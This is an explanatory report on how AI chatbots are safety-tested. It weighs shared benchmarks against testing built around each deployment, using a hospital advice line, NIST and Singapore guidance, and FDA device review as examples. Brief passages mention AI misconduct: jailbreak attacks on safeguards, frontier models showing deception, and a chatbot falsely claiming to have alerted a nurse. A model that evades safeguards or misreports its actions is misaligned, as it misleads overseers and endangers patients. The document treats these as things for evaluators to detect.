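MLCommons now publishes results in English and French, and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions. It has also released a draft benchmark, version 0.5, for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The draft uses the same hazards and grading logic as the ordinary test and measures how much worse a system does under attack. Some of the attacks combine text with images.

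Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that several frontier models received grades of Good or Very Good in ordinary use. All the models tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. The ordinary grade is therefore a poor guide for anyone worried about determined attackers. It's also fairly coarse, so a buyer choosing among leading models with the same or neighbouring grades has to look at the results for each hazard.

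### NIST's tests on unseen data

In July 2026, NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on data the developers have never seen. Outside groups supply the data, each providing an original dataset and a task to perform on it. NIST (2026) says it will publish a leaderboard giving each model's score on each dataset, with a measure of uncertainty.

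AITE started with three tests and results from one model. NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. The first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and all three test how well vision language models analyse images. None is a safety evaluation in the sense used here. The video task concerns public safety, but it measures whether a model can do useful work, not whether it causes harm. NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that nobody should expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

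The design is still relevant to safety testing because it shows that a test can be the same for every model and also be built around one use. A hospital that supplied a large sample of its patients' messages could have every submitted model answer them. The comparison would be fair and would avoid the problem of testing on an unfamiliar population. But the hospital would not learn how a model behaves with the hospital's instructions and a nurse checking the replies, because AITE tests the model, not the finished system.

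Standardized and context-specific tests conflict mainly when one set of items has to serve many buyers. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks and datasets. If enough models were tested on all of them, researchers could estimate how much the ranking of models changes from one dataset to another, an interaction that a single test cannot measure. NIST says only that this might allow some generalization in some circumstances, which seems about right.

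### A testing body for frontier models

Also in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organization that would test the most capable models before release. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* bases the organization on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US brokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

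The new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and could look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

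Two details complicate the case for a common test. Hassabis wants to update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, and replace outdated ones. That would keep them relevant, but scores from March and December would not be comparable unless some models took both versions. He also expects the body to consult the leading laboratories when it develops its first tests. A single developer could no longer pick a flattering test, but the laboratories together would have some influence over the test they all took. Hassabis's remedy is for the body to build enough expertise to write its own hidden tests "independent of the Labs to prevent overfitting".

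Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the laboratories were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of that month the plan no longer included a federal overseer. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the three companies would go ahead without the government, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

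The authority may not test anything itself. The working group was still discussing this, according to 李's account of the same report for a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of the testing, and the two bodies had not settled how to divide the work. The definite plans were to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how laboratories should carry out their earlier safety promises, and certify auditors. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so the comparison would be of limited use to a buyer considering a Meta model. Some people in the industry also feared that the standards would become a barrier to competitors.

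The content of any common standard was also still undecided at the end of November, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered what the company called a starting point for shared safety standards.

Even a good test would not be enough. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless other measures back them up, such as a duty to fix the faults the testers find. The companies had not said what enforcement powers their authority would have.

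### When a biased test still ranks correctly

Supporters of common tests admit that the tests are imperfect, but they argue that an error shared across models does little harm to a comparison. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy still shows which of two people weighs more.

For a safety test with judge models, the reply can be made exact. Let *t* be the true share of a chatbot's replies that violate the standard. Suppose the judge misses a share *u* of the violations and wrongly flags a share *v* of the safe replies. Then, apart from sampling error:

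measured rate = (1 − *u*)*t* + *v*(1 − *t*) = *v* + (1 − *u* − *v*)*t*

If *u* and *v* are the same for every chatbot, the measured rate rises with the true rate whenever *u* + *v* is less than 1. This only requires the judge to be more likely to flag a violation than a safe reply. Even a bad judge that meets this condition will put the chatbots in the right order, given enough prompts.

The table applies the formula to a new model that truly violates the standard in 2% of its replies and a reference system that does so in 4%.

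| Judge's errors | New model | Reference system | New model's rate as a multiple of the reference's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| Misses 30% of violations | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.50 |
| Also flags 5% of safe replies | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| Same, but flags only 2% of the reference's safe replies | 6.3% | 4.7% | 1.33 |

Missed violations don't change the ratio, which favours grading against a reference system. False alarms are worse because, although they leave the order intact, they make the new model look only slightly safer than the reference when it is twice as safe. They also make the test less sensitive. The gap of 1.3 points is about four standard errors with 12,000 independent prompts to each system, but little more than one with 1,000, which is another reason to pay for a large shared test.

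The order in the last row is wrong. The judge is harsher on the new model's safe replies, perhaps because they are blunter, and this bias is larger than the true gap in safety between the models. More prompts would only make people more confident in the wrong order. A biased test ranks two models correctly unless the bias favours the less safe one by more than the true gap. The true gaps are small on a shortlist of good models, so bias is another reason a common test may rank them wrongly.

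Anand's finding that judges differ in which systems they favour suggests this is a real risk. Evaluators can check for it, but they have to compare the judges' error rates for each model separately, because an overall accuracy figure won't reveal it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 2%, people would need to check about 600 safe replies from each model.

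A judge that ranks models correctly can still be wrong about which ones meet a fixed safety threshold. If a regulator allowed violations in up to 5% of replies, the judge in the third row would fail the new model, whose true rate is 2%, and the judge in the second row would pass a model whose true rate was 6%. An authority that decides which models may be released therefore needs to know the judge's error rates, but a buyer who only wants the safer of two models can often manage without them. Tracking trends requires the error rates to stay the same over time. If MLCommons improved its judges so that they missed fewer violations, models could appear to become more dangerous in the year of the change.

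The choice of prompts can also reverse a ranking, as it did for the hospital's two chatbots. But if one model is at least as safe as another on every kind of prompt, it will be at least as safe on any mixture of them. A buyer can check for this in AILuminate's results for each hazard. If one model is ahead on all 12, it will stay ahead however the benchmark weights them. That model could still be less safe in ways the prompts don't test, including harms that develop only over a long conversation.

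## The case for tests built around each deployment

AILuminate tests a chatbot without the instructions, patient records and nurse's checks that the hospital might add. Supporters of context-specific evaluation think that such additions, and each patient's own circumstances, largely decide whether anyone comes to harm. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an AI system causes harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what safeguards.
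2. A test of the bare model leaves out the users, the purpose and the safeguards.
3. So such a test cannot by itself support the claim that a deployed system is safe.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They observed that companies were investing heavily in red teaming their models before release and policymakers were looking for a threshold of training compute above which models become dangerous. Both efforts assume that safety is something a model has or lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think questions about safety are meaningful only in a specified context, and they compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for harm.

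A parent whose toddler has just opened a packet of paracetamol might ask how many tablets are dangerous, and so might someone who is thinking of suicide. The bare model receives the same words in both cases, so it cannot tailor its answer to the person. A hospital's system might have a record showing that the patient left a psychiatric ward last week, and could pass the conversation to a nurse.

Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. With the hospital's mix of messages, chatbot A gave unsafe replies to 16% and chatbot B to 11.5%. If a nurse read every reply from A and caught nine in ten of the unsafe ones, unsafe advice would reach patients in 1.6% of A's conversations, compared with 11.5% of B's if nobody checked them. A test of the models alone gives the same two figures with or without a nurse. The hospital can't assume that she catches nine in ten, because someone who has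 just read two hundred good replies may miss the next bad one.

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, who come from universities and several AI companies, agree that evaluations "cannot be 'one size fits all.'" In their example of misinformation, evaluators can check a model's output for factual errors, but they need studies with people to find out whether anyone believes the errors, and they have to look at the wider system to find out how the errors spread. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that, by December 2023, less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it, and less than 10% considered the broader context. They also say that the existing alternatives, red teaming and case-by-case audits, fall far short of a systematic assessment.

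The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay overstates its argument. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The same is true of tests. If a model knows nothing about growing pathogens, a chatbot built on it won't teach anyone to grow them unless the builder adds documents or tools that supply the knowledge. A test of the bare model can therefore show that one source of danger is missing, but not that the finished system is safe.

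### When the attacker chooses the context

A hospital can describe its patients to testers, but a criminal chooses where and how to use a model. He can lie about his purpose or split a task into questions that each look harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an adversary can use a model without giving it any details of the setting, which is why they don't want to leave decisions about misuse to the model. The same fact seems to count against context-specific testing, since there is no fixed context to build the test around.

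Security specialists deal with this by writing a threat model, a description of the attacker that a system has to withstand. In a November 2026 draft report on adversarial machine learning, NIST sorts attacks on AI agents partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A tester who has specified all three no longer needs to know where the attack will come from. The tester then looks for the worst result that such an attacker could cause, instead of measuring the failure rate over a typical range of messages.

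Suppose that each attempt to make the hospital's chatbot reveal another patient's record has a 0.1% chance of success, and that attempts are independent. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the hospital locks an account after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker with one account has only a 2% chance. An attacker with 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, so the chance is again 63%. The hospital can't interpret the 0.1% figure until it decides which of these attackers it wants to stop. A test of the bare model would also miss the effect of locking accounts.

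Standardized tests suit some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every public model and use the most helpful one, so the threat model is much the same for all of them. Evaluators can write it once and run the same test on each model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requests public comment on draft common guidance for such tests. If a developer releases a model's weights publicly, an attacker can also remove the filters around it. Evaluators should then test something close to the bare model, with the best prompts and tools the attacker could find. Deployment-specific tests are most useful against misuse that depends on what the deployer has added, such as access to patient records.

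### The same advice for different people

If harm depends on who the user is, the same reply should be safe for some people and unsafe for others. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference in *Safe for Whom?* They used language models to turn about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance into general questions, such as how to tell whether drinking is becoming a problem. They put 48 of these questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

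They also recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health and family situation. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each reply on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular client whose profile it was given. The chatbots did not receive the profiles in this first study, so their replies were the same for both ratings.

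| Client's vulnerability | Judge without the profile | Judge with the profile, health | Judge with the profile, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 (moderately safe) | About 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) | 3 |

Real users may mention some of their circumstances, so in a second study Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and the other used the facts that users said they were most likely to mention. Results for the two versions did not differ significantly, partly because the lists were so similar. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five factors for health and 3.75 for finance. Adding more facts raised the score for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, but the judge with the profile and the judge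 without it still gave scores about one point apart.

The direction of these results is plausible, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge against human experts, and they warn against relying on the exact numbers. Their published instructions also allowed the judge that saw the profiles to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than the scoring rules suggested, and users with strong resources one point higher. That adjustment could account for half of the two-point drop in the first study and all of the gap that remained in the second.

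The study also tested models without a deployer's instructions or safeguards. It is evidence that harm depends on the user, but it didn't measure how a filter or a nurse would change that harm. The method also doesn't require a separate test for each deployment. Every model answered the same questions, so a standardized test could use the same profiles and report a score for each group of users.

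### Too many uses to test

General-purpose chatbots are hard to test in this way because people use them for almost anything. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers often design generative AI to be open-ended. The eight topics and three levels of vulnerability in *Safe for Whom?* make 24 combinations. Testing each one in five languages and with four sets of tools would bring the total to 480, and that would cover only health and finance. Kempermann and colleagues accept that covering every combination of user and situation may be impossible.

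This problem is serious for the developer but much less so for the hospital, which has one advice line. A developer can estimate how its chatbot does on average by sampling from the ways people actually use it. Weidinger and colleagues mention two early efforts to learn from real conversations, Anthropic's Clio and AllenAI's WildBench. In the earlier worked example, sixteen randomly sampled contexts were enough to rank models by their average with a coefficient of 0.80.

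A developer that is more worried about serious harm can start with the people most likely to suffer it. Kempermann and colleagues recommend giving priority to highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations. The results describe those users and situations, and the developer shouldn't present them as an average for everyone. Either way, some uses will remain untested, and an honest developer would say which ones.

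### Building the hospital's test

Two sets of guidance from 2026 explain how to build a test around a deployment. One is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Marks (2026) explains in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that the draft has four stages rather than a standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks gives the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate".

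The other guidance comes from Singapore. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), drew on tests of real products and on comments from more than 60 companies. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), published in July by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, adapted its steps. Singapore's advice adds much of the practical detail to NIST's stages, which give the order of work.

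**Articulate and organize.** The hospital starts with the decision it has to make, which is whether either chatbot may answer patients and under what supervision. It then writes down the context of use. Medical device regulators ask manufacturers for a similar statement of intended use.

| Part of the context | At the hospital | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Patients and relatives, many of whom write briefly or in a second language | 70% of the ordinary test messages are vague |
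| Purpose | Advice on symptoms, medicines and recovery | Some messages ask for things outside this purpose, such as a prescription |
| Additions to the model | The hospital's instructions and access to records | Testers run the whole product with the records of invented patients |
| Safeguards | A nurse who checks replies | Nurses take part in the test |
| Worst outcomes | A missed emergency, or disclosure of another patient's data | Testers add extra emergencies and attempts to extract data |

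The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests asking which risks the safeguards don't cover and what would happen if the safeguards failed. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* list four common risks to start from: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. At the hospital, a hallucination might be an invented dose. Missed emergencies aren't on the list, so the hospital has to add them from its own experience.

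**Define and construct.** The hospital now has to say exactly what counts as an unsafe reply, and its own protocol would settle cases such as the swollen calf after a hip operation. In NIST's terms, the finished assessment puts the system through Events and uses Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. One Event could be a simulated day of patient messages, with a marking guide and a log reader as Tools. The data might cover missed emergencies or breaches of privacy.

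The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises testers to access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of past conversations. Testers also have to isolate it from live services, because a test that sent real alerts to a hospital ward or wrote in real patients' records would be dangerous.

The test messages have to be representative but also cover rare cases, and these aims conflict. If emergencies make up 2% of messages, a representative sample of 600 will contain only about 12. The hospital could use 500 ordinary messages and 100 emergencies instead. Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe replies to 10 of the ordinary messages and 20 of the emergencies. The raw failure rate is 5%, but that overstates the rate in normal use because the test contains so many emergencies. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 2.4%. The hospital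 should look at both this average and the 20% failure rate for emergencies, which would probably rule out using the chatbot without supervision.

Fixed rules can check simple facts, such as whether the chatbot told the patient to call an ambulance. Clinicians or a judge model have to assess the rest, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute warns that judge models can be inconsistent and may have the same biases as the system under test. The Institute also recommends comparing what an AI agent says it did with what it actually did. If the chatbot writes "I've told the nurse", the testers should check the logs for an alert. To find out how many unsafe replies the nurses catch, the hospital can show them a mix of safe and known unsafe replies without saying which are which.

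An earlier NIST pilot called ARIA similarly combined prepared prompts, red teaming and field tests. After testing with simulated messages, the hospital might run a small trial in which a nurse approves every reply.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests setting pass marks by treating some failures as unacceptable whatever the average score, and comparing other results with those of an earlier version, a similar system or humans. The hospital could compare the chatbot with the nurses who now answer its phones.

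The rule on unacceptable failures is to fix each one and test again until it's resolved. That is sensible, but a chatbot that makes no mistakes in 100 test emergencies could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. The repeat test also needs new messages, because the repair may work only on the old ones. Testing individual components helps show what to repair. A dangerous reply may come from a chatbot that retrieved the wrong patient's record or misread the right one, and these faults need different fixes.

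Marks suggests asking what the test left out. The hospital may find that the chatbot does well on questions about medicines in English but that there is too little evidence about other languages. It could then approve the chatbot for English questions about medicines and leave the other messages to nurses. It would still have to watch for problems after launch, since the supplier may change the model and patients may change what they ask. Weidinger and colleagues give an example of such monitoring from medicine. Reports of side effects revealed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to different dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group at most risk.

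### What a small deployer can afford

All this takes time, technical skill and expert judgement. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, in Singapore and eight other places. The pilot shows that outside firms can do this testing, but it also suggests that deployers often need them, and a small clinic can't easily hire one. Organizations short of time or money increasingly turn to automated benchmarks, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, although NIST cautions that benchmarks don't suit every need.

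Standardized tests cost money to run as well as to build. Weidinger and colleagues report that running Stanford's HELM benchmark on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on A100 chips for the open ones. Everyone who reads the results benefits from that spending, while a clinic that tests its own chatbot usually has to pay for the whole test itself.

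The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators with small budgets to begin with a focused sample. This works well for common faults. If a chatbot mishandles 10% of messages about blood thinners, a test of 30 such messages has a 96% chance of revealing the problem. If it mishandles 1%, the chance is only 26%. A clinic that finds no faults in 30 messages therefore has reason to continue testing and little reason to remove the nurse. Unlike most testing firms, the clinic has staff who know what a safe answer looks like. It mainly lacks the technical skill to set up the test.

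Sharing the expensive parts would help more. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant that the firm and IMDA meant as a reference for people who test similar products. A group of hospitals could likewise share test messages, invented patients and a marking guide, and each could run them on its own system with its nurses. In the United States, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University runs the evaluations itself, with money from sponsors. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), large online panels carry out tasks with commercial AI products and describe how they used the tools or why they gave up. No organization has to reveal its data. But panel members may not behave like a particular hospital's patients, so the hospital would still have to check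 the results locally.

Even if hospitals shared materials, their results would depend partly on their own instructions and staff. If one hospital reports a failure rate of 2% and another 4%, a third can't tell whether the difference comes from the chatbots or the nurses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says system results are difficult to compare across deployments and lists shared reporting standards among the things still needed.

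## Medical device review: common rules, evidence for each use

When hospitals test their own chatbots, other hospitals can't easily compare the results. US medical device law handles this problem by applying the same review procedures to every manufacturer but requiring evidence specific to each product and its stated purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed devices this way since 1976. Its list of AI devices goes back to 1995, so it has probably reviewed AI this way for longer than any other regulator.

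### Intended use, risk classes and three routes to market

The FDA reviews a device for its intended use, which is its stated purpose, users and setting. The intended use largely determines what the manufacturer has to show. Software that moves suspicious brain scans to the top of a radiologist's list needs evidence that it flags the right scans. If the software instead reads the scans and reports that there is no bleeding, it needs much stronger evidence, because a doctor may act on the report without looking at the scan.

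Intended use also decides whether a product is a device. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the law covers AI intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but usually not software for scheduling or billing.

The law sorts devices into three classes by risk, from Class I, which includes tongue depressors, to Class III, which includes replacement heart valves. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Other devices usually take one of three routes to market.

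| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer has to show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the law | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, its predicate | Clearance |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no suitable predicate | The FDA's controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Authorization of a new type of device, which later products can use as a predicate |
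| Premarket approval | High risk | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective | Approval |

On every route, the FDA rules on a stated claim, much as an auditor gives an opinion. It doesn't produce a score that buyers could use to rank products.

### Equivalence as the test

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo route. This software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Two years later the company Eyenuk won 510(k) clearance for a rival product, EyeArt, with IDx-DR as the predicate. In a 510(k) review, the FDA works through a fixed series of questions:

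1. Is the predicate legally on the market? IDx-DR was.
2. Do both devices have the same intended use? Both look for more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes. A "no" here would have closed the 510(k) route.
3. Do they have the same technology? Both analyse retinal photographs, but with different algorithms and cameras.
4. Do the differences raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness? A different algorithm for the same task still raises the familiar question of how much disease it misses.
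5. Do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate? Eyenuk supplied a clinical study of its own.

The comparison takes the place of a pass mark. MLCommons also grades chatbots by comparison, but it uses the same two reference systems for every chatbot, whereas in the 510(k) system each newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next.

Suppose the first device of its type detects 90% of cases, and reviewers accept a new device as equivalent if it detects no more than two percentage points fewer than its predicate. If reviewers compare each new device with the one cleared just before it, the sixth new device could meet the rule and detect only 78% of cases. If they compared each device with the first one, no cleared device could fall below 88%.

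Designs and purposes can also drift. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the equivalence claim of an artificial hip that its manufacturer recalled in 2010 back through 95 devices and more than five decades. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) does the same for AI devices. More than a third of the devices in this study descended from products without AI, and in radiology the task often changed along the chain.

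The FDA has ways to limit drift. It doesn't let a manufacturer take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. A De Novo decision also comes with special controls, which can require particular tests of every later device of that type. A minimum detection rate in those controls would prevent the decline from 90% to 78%.

### How often there was clinical evidence

By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive. In counts of the FDA's public list from 2024 and 2025, about 97% of AI devices had come through the 510(k) route, which tests for equivalence. Few had gone through premarket approval.

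In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Windecker, Baj and colleagues checked the public summaries of 903 AI devices for clinical evidence.

| Evidence in the public summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 56% |
| A statement that the manufacturer did no such study | 218 | 24% |
| Neither | 180 | 20% |

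Only 41 of the 505 studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data. Twelve were randomized. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter looked at age groups.

A device can be good without a clinical study. Software that measures the volume of a kidney on a scan may need only technical checks, and manufacturers give the FDA more information than the public summaries contain. But a hospital choosing a product has only the summary, and often can't tell whether anyone tested the device on patients like its own. Under common rules, reviewers asked every manufacturer similar questions, but manufacturers supported their answers with very different amounts of evidence.

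### The Epic sepsis model

Results from even a large study at several sites may not hold at another site. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by calculating a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review.

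*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records from 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63 at Michigan.

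Hospitals choose the score at which the model raises an alert. The results below are for a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Many of those patients were already receiving treatment. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

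Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap, but the way the researchers measured success also matters. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the area under the curve rose to 0.80, within Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. By then the model may be picking up signs that doctors have already noticed, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the model gives useful warning. A buyer who saw only Epic's range couldn't have known how much depended on the timing.

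### Testing at every site, repeatedly

Results like these led Youssef, Pencina and colleagues to write *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). They argue that success at one outside hospital doesn't establish that a model will work at another, so each site should test the model on its own data before using it and at regular intervals afterward.

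Further studies of Epic's model support both parts of the proposal. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) measured its performance at nine hospitals in one network, and the area under the curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. This supports repeating the test, since staff could not have predicted the rise from a test done the previous year.

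The obvious objection to monitoring is its cost. The American Hospital Association suggested in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the FDA could require manufacturers to do the monitoring, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk. It also asked the agency to limit the burden on users. AdvaMed, which represents manufacturers, told the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements could harm both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported.

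Money can't entirely solve the problem of small samples. A hospital with 100 sepsis cases a year has about 25 each quarter. If a model truly catches 33% of them, the quarterly figure will usually fall between 15% and 51%, so the hospital can't tell a real decline from chance. Even if the model's performance doesn't change, a 5% chance of a false alarm at each quarterly check means the hospital will get at least one in about 19% of years.

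But the same hospital could have detected a failure as large as the one at Michigan. With 100 sepsis cases among about 1,430 stays, a measured area under the curve of 0.63 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.69, well below the lowest figure Epic reported. So a single local test before purchase is worthwhile even for a fairly small hospital. Gradual decline is harder to detect, and small hospitals would have to pool their data to find it early. They would first have to agree on what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

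### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

Most AI devices that the FDA regulates take a limited kind of input, such as a scan, and give a limited kind of answer, whereas a chatbot can receive almost any message and may reply differently each time. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, examines how the agency might review devices that use generative AI. The traditional method is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA thinks the range of inputs and outputs may now be "too large for such testing to be practical".

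The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, which ranges from giving information to directing someone to act to acting itself, either under supervision or alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through device review, gives several of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

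| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises on chest pain or a change of insulin dose |
| Acts without supervision | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The hospital's advice line would often be in the upper right-hand cell. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that adding "talk to your doctor" might not change that, because the reply could still steer the patient towards a particular action. The FDA is also considering errors in both directions, so needless referrals to the emergency department could count against a chatbot, as missed emergencies would.

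Manufacturers can't yet tell from the grid what evidence to collect. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't said how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes, or how much testing each region would require.

#### Shared benchmarks on the finished device

The FDA models its testing on how medicine assesses doctors, who pass common examinations and then practise under supervision. The "examination" would consist of benchmarks covering safety, clinical skill and consistent performance under different conditions. Software that carries out tasks in several steps would face extra tests. Innolitics counts ten elements in all, including recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, and performing equally well for patients with different accents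 or levels of literacy. A chatbot must stay within its scope even when someone tries to manipulate it, but refusing too many proper requests would also count as a failure.

According to the law firm WSGR, these benchmarks would mostly be published tests that many manufacturers could use, although a manufacturer might also write its own. The manufacturer would run them on the device that patients or doctors will use, with its instructions, documents and filters in place. WSGR expects results for the underlying model alone would be unlikely to establish that a device is competent.

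This approach comes close to combining standardized and context-specific testing. A hospital could compare two advice-line chatbots using the same test, with each chatbot tested in the form patients would use. The comparison wouldn't extend to a dosing calculator, because the FDA would choose the test elements according to each device's intended use and risk. Public tests would also have known weaknesses, including that a model may already have been trained on the questions. The FDA therefore asks whether independent organizations could keep hidden datasets and run some of the tests. Any person or model that marks the answers should be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

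#### Five levels of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results would not be enough, because benchmarks leave out real patients and working conditions. The FDA lists five ways to confirm such results, and Innolitics orders them from least to most by how rigorous they are and how much they expose patients. The table applies these five methods to the advice line.

| Level | At the hospital | What it would still miss |
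|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The chatbot answers stored messages from real patients | How patients respond to its questions |
| Shadow deployment | It answers live messages, but nobody acts on the answers | How patients and nurses respond |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors hold conversations with it | The confusion and fear of real patients |
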